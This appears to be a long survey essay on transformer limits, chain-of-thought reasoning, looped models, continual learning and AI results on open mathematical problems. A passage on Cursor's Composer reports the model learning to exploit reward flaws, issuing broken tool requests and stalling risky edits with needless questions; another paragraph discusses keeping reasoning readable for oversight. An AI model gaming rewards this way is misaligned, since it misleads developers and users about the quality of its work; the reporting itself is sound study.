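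Experiments with small networks support the same conclusion. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (Gaudreault and Mao, 2026) compares networks trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. One task was to determine whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones, which is the two-cup problem in another form. LSTMs got it right every time, while transformers scored 52%, about the same as guessing. This problem is in TC0, so the theorem doesn't explain the failure. The transformers had learned a method that worked only at the lengths they were trained on. Gaudreault and Mao's own recurrent network, which combines neighbouring symbols in a tree, also scored 100% and needed only about nine rounds for 500 symbols.

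### Problems with no known shortcut

Some problems seem to have no shortcut like combining swaps in pairs. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if circuits of a reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n, and inherently serial otherwise. By this definition, the five-cup problem is parallel.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, a pattern that grows row by row. Every cell is 0 or 1, and a table of eight rules sets each new cell from the three cells above it. The only known general method for finding a particular cell in row 1,000 is to work through the rows before it. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for it would also be a shortcut for every other polynomial-time computation. Colliding billiard balls can imitate a computer too, so the same argument applies to predicting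 physical systems. Other examples in the paper include making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that more parallel computation will not be enough for problems like these, and that progress requires more serial steps.

The hypothesis depends on another unproved separation, since every problem in P might turn out to be parallelizable. It also concerns the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues accept that most cases in practice may have a parallel solution, or an approximate one that is good enough. Mathematical questions are the weakest of their examples, because a school problem may involve only five or ten dependent calculations, and a network with dozens of layers could be deep enough for that.

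Video is a better example. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and hits other objects there. A model that tracks the hidden ball only has to update its position once per frame, but one that has lost track must work through every collision since the ball disappeared.

Their experimental evidence comes from other groups. In one simulated robot task, a network with 8 layers did better than one with 4 layers that were 16 times as wide. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. Both results suggest that serial steps help more than the same amount of parallel work, but neither shows that current systems can't carry out enough serial steps.

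Liu and colleagues also proved that a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many successive steps, stays in TC0 even with infinitely many steps if its underlying network is in TC0. The error after T steps is at most proportional to d/T, where d measures the complexity of the output. If the output stays the same size, then for any desired accuracy, a fixed number of steps is enough, however long the input is. In practice, diffusion language models have reached similar perplexity with 32 steps and with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained network and doesn't cover a model that writes a longer output for a harder problem.

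The paper distinguishes a network from the way people run it. It says that chain of thought takes a transformer beyond TC0, so it does not claim that language models are confined to that class. According to the paper, a fixed transformer can solve inherently serial problems if the number of forward passes grows with the input, but not if the number is the same for every input.

### Writing the steps down

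A model can track the cups by writing out their new order after every swap. One forward pass can then easily compute each new order from the last order and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how much writing out intermediate steps extends what transformers can compute. The table follows Kolaitis and Sengupta's summary of these and later results.

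| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every problem that takes linear time, and none that takes more than quadratic time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The proofs show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. Attention is well suited to this kind of search.

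These results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. Some also assume an idealised form of attention, and a real context window may be too short for the number of steps required. But training does find useful versions of the method. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found that writing out steps helped transformers with few layers on problems of this kind. A language model with a computer can also write a ten-line program for Rule 110 and run it for a million rows. The theorems therefore support a limit on a single forward pass, but not the strong claim that a transformer with written reasoning and tools can't do serial computation.

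Gaining serial depth this way takes a lot of computation, because each token requires a forward pass. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 96-layer model processes a training text of 32,768 tokens in 96 successive layer steps, but needs over 3 million to write a text of that length. A model that wrote five letters for each of 1,000 cup orders, at one token per letter, would need 5,000 successive forward passes.

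A token also carries little information. Inside a transformer, information can move to later layers and later tokens, but never back to earlier layers. A result from layer 50 can reach layer 1 only if the model writes it as a token. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits. The 27-billion-parameter model chooses each token using an internal list of 5,376 numbers. At 16 bits each, the list holds about 86,000 bits, although much of it may be redundant.

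This narrowness has an advantage for safety, because people can read what passes through. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation a model can do between readable outputs by counting the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the chain is at most 11,662 operations long. A single attention step takes up many of these, so the number of steps available for reasoning is far smaller. In a recurrent network, the limit grows in proportion to the length of the text. The paper suggests that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason, so hardware is not the only reason to leave recurrence out.

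### Looping inside the network

A looped model runs its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. In theory, this can be much faster than writing out intermediate steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, using as many loops as chain of thought uses written steps. When both are limited to about log n steps, looped transformers can do more. Each loop updates every position at once, so ten loops could do the ten rounds needed to combine 1,024 swaps. Ten written tokens would add only ten new positions, and a transformer with log n written steps is still limited to problems in TC0.

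In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one of the best-known looped language models, which has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a block of layers before choosing each token. They trained it from scratch, randomly varying the number of repetitions so that it would work with few or many. To save memory, they sent the training signal back through only the last eight repetitions. More repetitions improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, up to a point. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, notes that this point varies by task.

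Aviss's own model also carries its internal state from one token to the next. In each layer, it mixes the current token's numbers, h, with the same layer's output for the previous token, c:

h_new = (1 − α)h + αc,

where c is first rescaled. The model learns a separate α for each number, and the values ended up between 0.024 and 0.035. It can also make up to four passes through all its layers before it writes a token.

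Training on the exact recurrence would require processing each text one token at a time. Aviss instead processes the text twice. The first pass leaves out the mixing and handles all the tokens in parallel, and the second uses the outputs of the first as the previous states. Each training step took 2.08 times as long as usual. The method took little enough compute to convert the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a single GPU, using 6,579 school mathematics examples.

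The headline result is 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, compared with 46.0% for Gemma 3 trained on the same examples without the state stream. But a question counted as solved if the model got it right with one, two, three or four passes per token, and choosing the right number for each question requires the answer key. By that standard, making four independent random guesses at each four-option question would score 68%. With one pass per token throughout, the model scored 51.0% in one run and 55.1% in another. With four passes throughout, it scored 42.9%. On three other tests of mathematics and programming, its one-pass scores were within about a point of the comparison model's.

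The small gain with one pass may be real, but it is weak evidence for long serial computation inside the network. Aviss checked the two-pass shortcut against the exact recurrence at 92 positions in four short stretches of text, and both ranked the same next token highest every time. This agreement is reassuring about the training method, but the shortcut has a fixed depth, so at those positions the model did nothing that needed a long chain of internal steps.

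### Testing whether text is too narrow

To find out whether written reasoning limits models, researchers could train two models with the same data and the same amount of computation, one that reasons in text and one that reasons by looping. The test problems should vary in both the number of dependent steps and the amount of information each step passes to the next. The order of five cups takes only 7 bits, which fits in one token. The positions and velocities of 1,000 moving particles take about 96,000 bits at 16 bits per number, or more than 5,000 tokens, and every number can change at each step.

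A program can simulate particles, so both models should have access to a computer, and the problems should be hard to turn into code. The models might watch someone push a pile of odd-shaped objects around, partly out of sight, and predict where each one ends up. If the writing model matched the looping model but used more tokens, text would be able to carry enough information, but inefficiently, and the time per solved problem would measure how inefficiently. Text would carry too little information if the writing model's accuracy fell as the amount of information grew, no matter how many tokens it could use or how long it trained, while the looping model kept working. Internal looping would then be a missing component, although developers could build it from ordinary transformer layers.

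## Whether a trained model can go on learning

A model does not change its weights when it loops or writes its way through a long computation. If it spends a month learning how a warehouse runs, what it learns is stored only in its context window and its notes. Many researchers see this lack of continual learning as the largest gap between AI systems and people. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Sutskever later agreed. In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI", by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scored AI models on ten human abilities and gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less worried, and had said in August that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems".

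### Why developers freeze the weights

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before. Researchers described it in 1989, and a toy network with two weights can show it. The network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1, so it correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). Suppose it is then trained to output 0 for the input (1, 1), where it currently outputs 2. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so gradient descent lowers them equally until each is 0. The network's output for (1, 1) is now correct, but its output for (1, 0) has also fallen to 0. Training on both examples together would have found weights of 1 and −1, which give the correct output for both.

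Each weight in a large model contributes to many abilities, so an update can damage almost any of them. Developers limit the damage by mixing old training data in with the new. This takes much less compute than repeating all of pretraining, but it doesn't let a model learn from a single conversation as it happens.

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on long sequences of tasks. The networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. Sutton told Sequoia that a network's random starting weights give it a variety of features to build on, and that training gradually uses up this variety. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps giving new random weights to a few units that contribute little, and ordinary training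 then strengthens those that turn out to be useful. This keeps a network able to learn but doesn't protect old knowledge, which Sutton's separate step sizes are meant to do. He calls forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to combine the two methods within a couple of years.

Even if this problem were solved, developers would have reasons to keep the weights fixed. Serving users is much cheaper when they share the same weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the biggest drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval, which all apply only to that exact set of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi similarly warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may not be valid for a model that keeps learning.

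Users could also teach such a model to behave badly, on purpose or by accident. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes this as a problem of trust. Before companies let a model change itself routinely, they need to be able to detect poisoned data, test each update and undo it.

### The hippocampus and the cortex

People forget too, but gradually. Neuroscientists usually explain this by two parts of the brain learning at different speeds. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, so a new memory leaves most of the others unchanged. The cortex learns slowly, by small changes to connections that many memories share. The hippocampus also replays recent experiences, partly during sleep, which lets the cortex absorb them a little at a time along with older material. Training the toy network on both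 examples together had the same effect.

Transformer compares today's models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison leaves out learning through practice, which can survive this kind of memory loss. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events. He still got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised. A notebook could have replaced some of the memory Molaison lost, but a model with frozen weights also can't improve slowly through practice as he did.

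The AI company Baseten's lab (2026) thinks the comparison with people makes the problem look easier than it is. A surgeon doesn't also know tax law, fluid dynamics and Mandarin, but a model that knows all of them has to keep everything consistent whenever it learns something, so learning gets harder as the model becomes more general. Baseten adds that parts of an adult's brain, such as those that handle the sounds of speech, stopped changing much decades ago. Javed's counterexample is that some people who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but learn to within two or three years by watching their feet. So even some of the brain's most basic skills can still change. A developer could also avoid much of the problem Baseten describes by letting a copy of the model specialise, as people do, and leaving the original unchanged.

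### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In March 2026 Byrnes gave a more basic reason to doubt that language models can learn as people do. He thinks discussions of continual learning focus too much on losing track of information and too little on building new knowledge. His examples of building knowledge are learning algorithms such as DeepMind's Deep Q-network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, and AlphaZero. Both started from random weights and kept improving without an expert to copy, and each built on what it had already learned.

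Suppose developers train a transformer to predict every next move of a Deep Q-network as the network learns the game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million updates. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by producing the moves it predicts are most likely.

The transformer may well imitate the network as it played at one particular stage. To imitate the learning, it would have to keep getting better as the network did. The network improved by changing its own weights a million times according to its own update rule. The transformer's weights are frozen, so it would have to compute the effect of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while it runs.

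An ideal imitator could do this by searching through every possible program and finding the Deep Q-network's learning algorithm. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space for the weights that best predict the moves, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect a forward pass with those weights to contain a whole separate learning algorithm. In practice, he argues, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run those steps and change the weights, which is running the algorithm rather than imitating it.

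Byrnes applies this to people with an imaginary man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of learning, at least in a way that would extend to years spent building a field absent from the model's training data.

Amodei has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing human geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years, and expects they would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He then imagines putting a whole textbook in a model's context window. The book covers a science wildly different from anything in the model's training data. He asks whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, and answers "absolutely not". If he is right, frozen models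 sealed in a data centre could hardly invent such a field themselves. Byrnes allows that future models might match what the geniuses would do in the first minute.

He also lists conclusions that readers should not draw from the argument, including that language models are dumb and that they can't possibly scale to superintelligence. He doesn't rule out that developers could build a continually learning system around a language model.

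### How far learning in context can go

Byrnes says that allowing the transformer 10,000 forward passes of written reasoning would change nothing. A transformer that can write enough steps can carry out any computation, so written reasoning could make a difference in principle, but he has a good case in practice because of the number of tokens required. The 2013 Deep Q-network had roughly 680,000 weights, so writing out the new weights after each of a million updates would take 680 billion tokens, at one token per weight.

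Models can imitate a few steps of training inside the network. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how attention can do it. Suppose the context contains examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, and a simple linear model with weights w has to predict the answer for a new input x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where η is the size of the step. The prediction is then

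w · x = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

This adds up the old answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer does the same calculation, so each layer can imitate one step of training. Byrnes cites this result himself. A network with 60 layers might imitate dozens of training steps for a small model, far fewer than a million.

Algorithm distillation is a more direct challenge. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind recorded the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning agents and trained a transformer to predict the next action from long stretches of that history. With its weights frozen, the transformer then got better at new tasks from the same families over repeated attempts, and it needed fewer attempts than the agents it had copied. Byrnes is cautious about the result. The tasks were small, and new ones differed from the old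 in limited ways, such as the position of a hidden goal in a dark room. Remembering a position takes only a few bits, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that a model can learn a detail in context than that it can build up years of expertise.

But the distilled transformer learned by a faster method than its teachers used, which points to a weakness in Byrnes's argument. A model doesn't have to reproduce another system's learning algorithm to reach the same skill. Leading models also learn by more than imitation, since reinforcement learning rewards them for finishing tasks, which can involve making good use of what they discover along the way. The question is then how much new competence a context window can hold, and in the textbook example Byrnes gives only his opinion on this.

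One of Byrnes's readers suggested a way around any such limit. A model would repeatedly learn as much as it could in context, use the result to write training data, and train a new version of itself on that data. Byrnes replied that the continual learning in such a system would come from the code that assembles the data and runs gradient descent, not from imitation. His answer is consistent, but he concedes a lot by giving it. If the loop works, developers can keep the transformer and add the loop around it, and the hard part is updating the weights without damaging the model.

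### Longer contexts and better notes

Amodei suspects that even the loop is unnecessary. He told Patel in February 2026 that the general skills from pretraining and reinforcement learning may already be enough when combined with a context of a million tokens. He sees longer contexts as an engineering problem, both in training on long texts and in serving them to users. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", or an irresistible distraction. He expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

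A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which a person could read in around 50 hours. Patel's example of the problem is a video editor who after six months knows what the audience likes and what the employer will reject. Six months at eight hours a day is about 1,000 hours of experience. A complete record won't fit in the window, so the model has to select and summarise, and good notes become as important as a large window.

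*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares written notes with changes to the weights. The researchers gave models based on Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 a series of tasks or updates and tested them along the way on earlier and later ones. Among the methods that use written notes, GEPA rewrites the model's instructions based on its mistakes, and ACE keeps a playbook of advice. Among those that change the weights, SDFT trains on examples while keeping the new model close to its previous version, and GRPO uses reinforcement learning.

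| What changed | With written instructions or notes | With new weights |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of task (tool use, then finance, then biology) | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting level on all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia | GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO learned some new facts without losing old ones; SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved |
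| The stock market (predicting whether a share would rise after a company's annual report) | GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years | SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, from around 50% |
| A mailbox that the agent itself was altering | ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% | Training on a stronger model's examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 40.0% |

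The researchers conclude that written methods alone are not enough in most of these settings. The finance result, though, may be due to how GEPA stored its notes. It had one set of instructions and rewrote them for biology, whereas an agent with a separate file for each kind of work could have gone back to the finance file. The stock market result is harder to attribute to poor note-keeping, because the useful patterns were faint and spread over many reports, which makes them difficult to put into words. SDFT accumulated some of them in the weights. All the main comparisons used a small model that didn't write out its reasoning, so stronger models might keep much better notes.

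*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by more than 50 professionals, tests stronger models on 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an engineer works on an old processor design, listing the fixes it lacks, diagnosing a faulty counter, adapting a fix, preparing a security review and finally writing a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to get the next. Its weights stay frozen, but it can keep memories and reusable procedures from one job to the next.

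The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.67% of assignments when it had one chance to revise after feedback, and finished 28 of the 120 jobs. These figures understate how well it did on later assignments, because a failure ends the job and every remaining assignment counts as failed. When it reached the fourth assignment, it passed 85% of the time, compared with 86% for the first, although the jobs that got that far were probably easier for it. An AI grader, which agreed with people on 96.86% of individual checklist items, passed a submission only if it satisfied every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items, so some good work probably failed.

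The same six models passed an average of 28.17% of assignments in one harness (the software that manages a model's memory and tools) and 16.75% in another. Developers can therefore improve results considerably without changing the weights. But the two harnesses may differ in more than memory, and a high score can come from skills the model had from the start.

### Putting new knowledge into the weights

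Changing a model's weights has worked better with varied data than with plain repetition. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. They asked the model some questions that required repeating the fact and others that required using it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

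After learning the twentieth fact, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier ones if it had seen each fact repeated in two fixed forms, and 46% if it had seen each in 24 varied examples. In a further experiment, retention depended on how the team taught the later facts. After learning ten new facts, the model remembered an earlier one about 45% of the time if the new ones came with varied examples, and about 8% if they came as repeated statements. How the team had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference.

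The forgotten facts were not completely lost. When the repetition-trained model failed every question about a fact, it still gave the original sentence a much higher probability than it had before learning the fact. So some forgetting is a failure to use information still stored in the weights, and a better method might recover that information. For now, putting notes in the prompt is far more reliable for single facts. The untrained model answered 91% of questions when given the fact this way, though under a more lenient marking scheme.

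Many updates of this kind use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + αBA.

B and A are thin matrices, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Training even a small correction for every new document takes time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), a Sakana AI project, instead trained a second network to read a document once and output the correction's B and A directly. The network was trained to produce corrections that make the model answer without the document as it would with the document in its prompt.

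On questions that require combining several facts from long documents, the corrected model scored about 86% as high as the original did when reading the text. Producing the correction took 0.2 seconds, while conventional training on 25 practice questions per document took nearly eight minutes and reached only 75%. To answer a question about a 128,000-token document, the original 2-billion-parameter model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, and the corrected one needed less than 50 megabytes.

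Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, and the experiments support him so far. They test whether a model can find information from a document, not whether it gets better at anything. The correction also grows with each chunk of text, as a file of notes would. A faster way to store documents is still a useful part of the loop his reader proposed.

Google has tried changing the network itself. Its Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to several layers of memory that change at different speeds. Fast layers take in new information and slow ones preserve what the model learned earlier, much as the hippocampus and cortex are thought to. Hope, a model built this way, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks, but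 it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that the design was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication *Transformer* that it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

A similar division of labour works with ordinary transformers. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, the text in the context window is the fast part and the weights are the slow part. The context holds the details of a task, so the weights have to change less. Combining the two took as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone needed. The resulting models forgot less and learned the next task better than models trained only by changing the weights, so the method also protected plasticity. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated an agent's weights while it worked and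 stored its past attempts to reuse in training. On the one adversarial task they tested, what the agent learned this way carried over to later situations better than what it learned in context, and the agent forgot less.

Cursor already does this commercially with Composer, its programming agent. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions from many users, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and produces a new version every five hours. In one test, the agent's edits survived 2.28% more often, and complaints in users' next messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and the model also learned to exploit flaws in the rewards. It sometimes made broken requests to its tools because these weren't penalized, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Composer shows that frequent updates are practical when thousands of people do similar work and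 their reactions are easy to measure. Those conditions don't hold for the warehouse manager, who has one warehouse and may wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

### Telling stored facts from skill

According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, researchers at Engram, a startup that works on putting new knowledge into weights, expect notes and weight updates to eventually be used together. How much each must contribute depends on whether what a model learns from experience can be written down. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a model could reason with a fact as well as recite it. After training by repetition, 26 to 28% of the model's answers contained the right fact but didn't use it correctly. With varied examples the figure was 3 to 4%, though reasoning with one fact is still much less than mastering a trade.

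A better test would use work that is new to the model and takes practice. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Three copies of one model could each play such a game for 100 hours. One would lose its memory after every session, another would keep notes, and the third would also update its weights. Comparing the first two would show how much the notes help. *Continual Learning Exam* describes a version of this comparison, in which the agent's memory is reset before each job, but does not run it.

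The second copy's notes should then go to a copy that has never played. If the new copy immediately plays as well as the one that wrote the notes, what the second copy learned from experience was information that text can hold, which supports Amodei's position. If all the copies with notes level off while the copy with changing weights keeps improving and can still do its old work, some of what that copy learned was skill that could not be written down in notes. The comparison of eight methods on Qwen3 came closest to this test, but it used fixed sets of examples for most of its tasks and never passed one model's notes to another.

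Patel also asks how fast an AI trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. An easier test would be to give that model a modern physics textbook and ask it to solve problems the book doesn't cover. This would turn Byrnes's example of a textbook on an unknown science into an experiment. But so few texts survive from before 1700 that a failure might only show that the model was too weak to begin with. A later cut-off, such as 1900, would leave much more text to train on and still exclude relativity and quantum mechanics.

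## What today's systems do on new problems and long tasks

Open mathematical conjectures test whether models can go beyond the texts they learned from, because there is no proof to copy. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled five famous problems that had been open for 35 to 167 years.

### Five open problems

OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found arrangements that give slightly more, and conjectured that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's exact result, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), is that for some ε above 0, there are ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. Nine mathematicians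 from outside OpenAI verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

The model used known mathematical tools, but nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Several experts added that proving Erdős right would have been a richer result, because such proofs usually take new insights that also help with other problems.

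In September an OpenAI system solved a harder problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach a point where the equations break down. The prize version allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid, as Quanta Magazine explains. OpenAI's system proved that the equations can break down. According to Patel's interview with the OpenAI researcher *Noam Brown* (2026), the system's 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed a century.

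OpenAI released the proof, so mathematicians could check it line by line. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on a rival proof, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about where OpenAI's proof came from. The company denied all the allegations. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result.

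The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it in October 2026 and within a day rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures. Mathematicians had proved one of them in three dimensions only the year before.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23, also come with Lean versions. The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand operations, and the new proofs establish that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

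On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and found every step valid. Claude had tried the problem and failed earlier in the year, but according to Anthropic, that attempt raised the minimum share of the relevant points known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

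MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of how he and Claude worked on the proof. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what a model would do alone.

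### Going beyond the training data

The problems behind the five results had no existing answers. The results therefore refute critics' earlier claim that language models can only repeat or blend what is in their training data, if "blend" means staying close to existing answers. The unit distance result fits well with a weaker claim, that models can apply known methods in new places but can't invent methods.

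Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could refute the weaker version too. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody knows yet whether Claude's proof contains either. Williams writes that it is too long and rough for mathematicians to tell.

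Almost nobody predicted the timing. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Supporters of the scaling view were right about the direction of progress. They expected reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and more computation at run time to keep improving results. Silver and Sutton, who hold the weak-training view, also expected rapid progress in mathematics, where a system can practise against a proof checker. The missing-component view did worst, since Cao thought language models could not produce truly new ideas and Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools. Byrnes also compared the brain's undiscovered learning algorithm with the Riemann hypothesis, and that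 comparison now suggests that a language model might help find the algorithm.

### Proving and asking

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these results cover only part of mathematics. He sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts that progress has favoured work that is easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. But he argues that the ability to ask powerful questions may matter less than people think, because AI solved a Millennium problem without it. He adds that inventing group theory was worth more to mathematicians than any list of solved conjectures, but AI developers mostly want to know which training methods work. Models can find that out by trying them.

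Patel wrote this a week before the Riemann proof. That proof and the results on local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP make it hard to argue that AI is good mainly at counterexamples. Ord's objection still applies, because people had posed all five problems decades earlier.

Patel may be right about how useful problem-solving is, but Ord's point matters more for general agency. The manager of a failing warehouse has no list of open problems and has to work out which question to ask. However, the lack of evidence may partly reflect what people have asked models to do. Developers have mostly given them famous problems because solving one impresses people, while it can take decades to find out whether a new question was a good one. That delay also makes it very hard to use rewards to train models to ask good questions.

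### Simple failures from 2025

In 2025 Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI, argued from failures on much simpler tasks that AGI would need new breakthroughs. His post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes asking several leading models for the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, pieces disappeared and reappeared. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution as the shortest, but an online solver found one with 15 moves.

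Other models failed at tasks that a child could do. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at noughts and crosses to the same strategy, even with the earlier games in its context window. Several models could not consistently follow an instruction to ask only one question at a time. In a story Claude helped write, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an item that was still in its pocket.

Sotala thought that models were applying familiar patterns without checking whether they fitted. His best evidence was that Claude knew how to solve the sliding puzzle but used that knowledge only after a hint. When he asked about such puzzles in general before giving it the same board, Claude named a suitable algorithm, then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. The board has only 60,480 possible arrangements, so a program can easily search them all.

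Sotala also wrote that if later models passed all his tests, this would be no evidence at all that they could reach AGI, because developers could read his post and train models on exactly those tasks. Without such training, passing a test must make a missing ability less likely if failing it makes one more likely. A fair test of his claim therefore needs new problems that developers haven't seen.

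### Games without instructions

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well systems handle new problems, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps many of the problems secret. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%.

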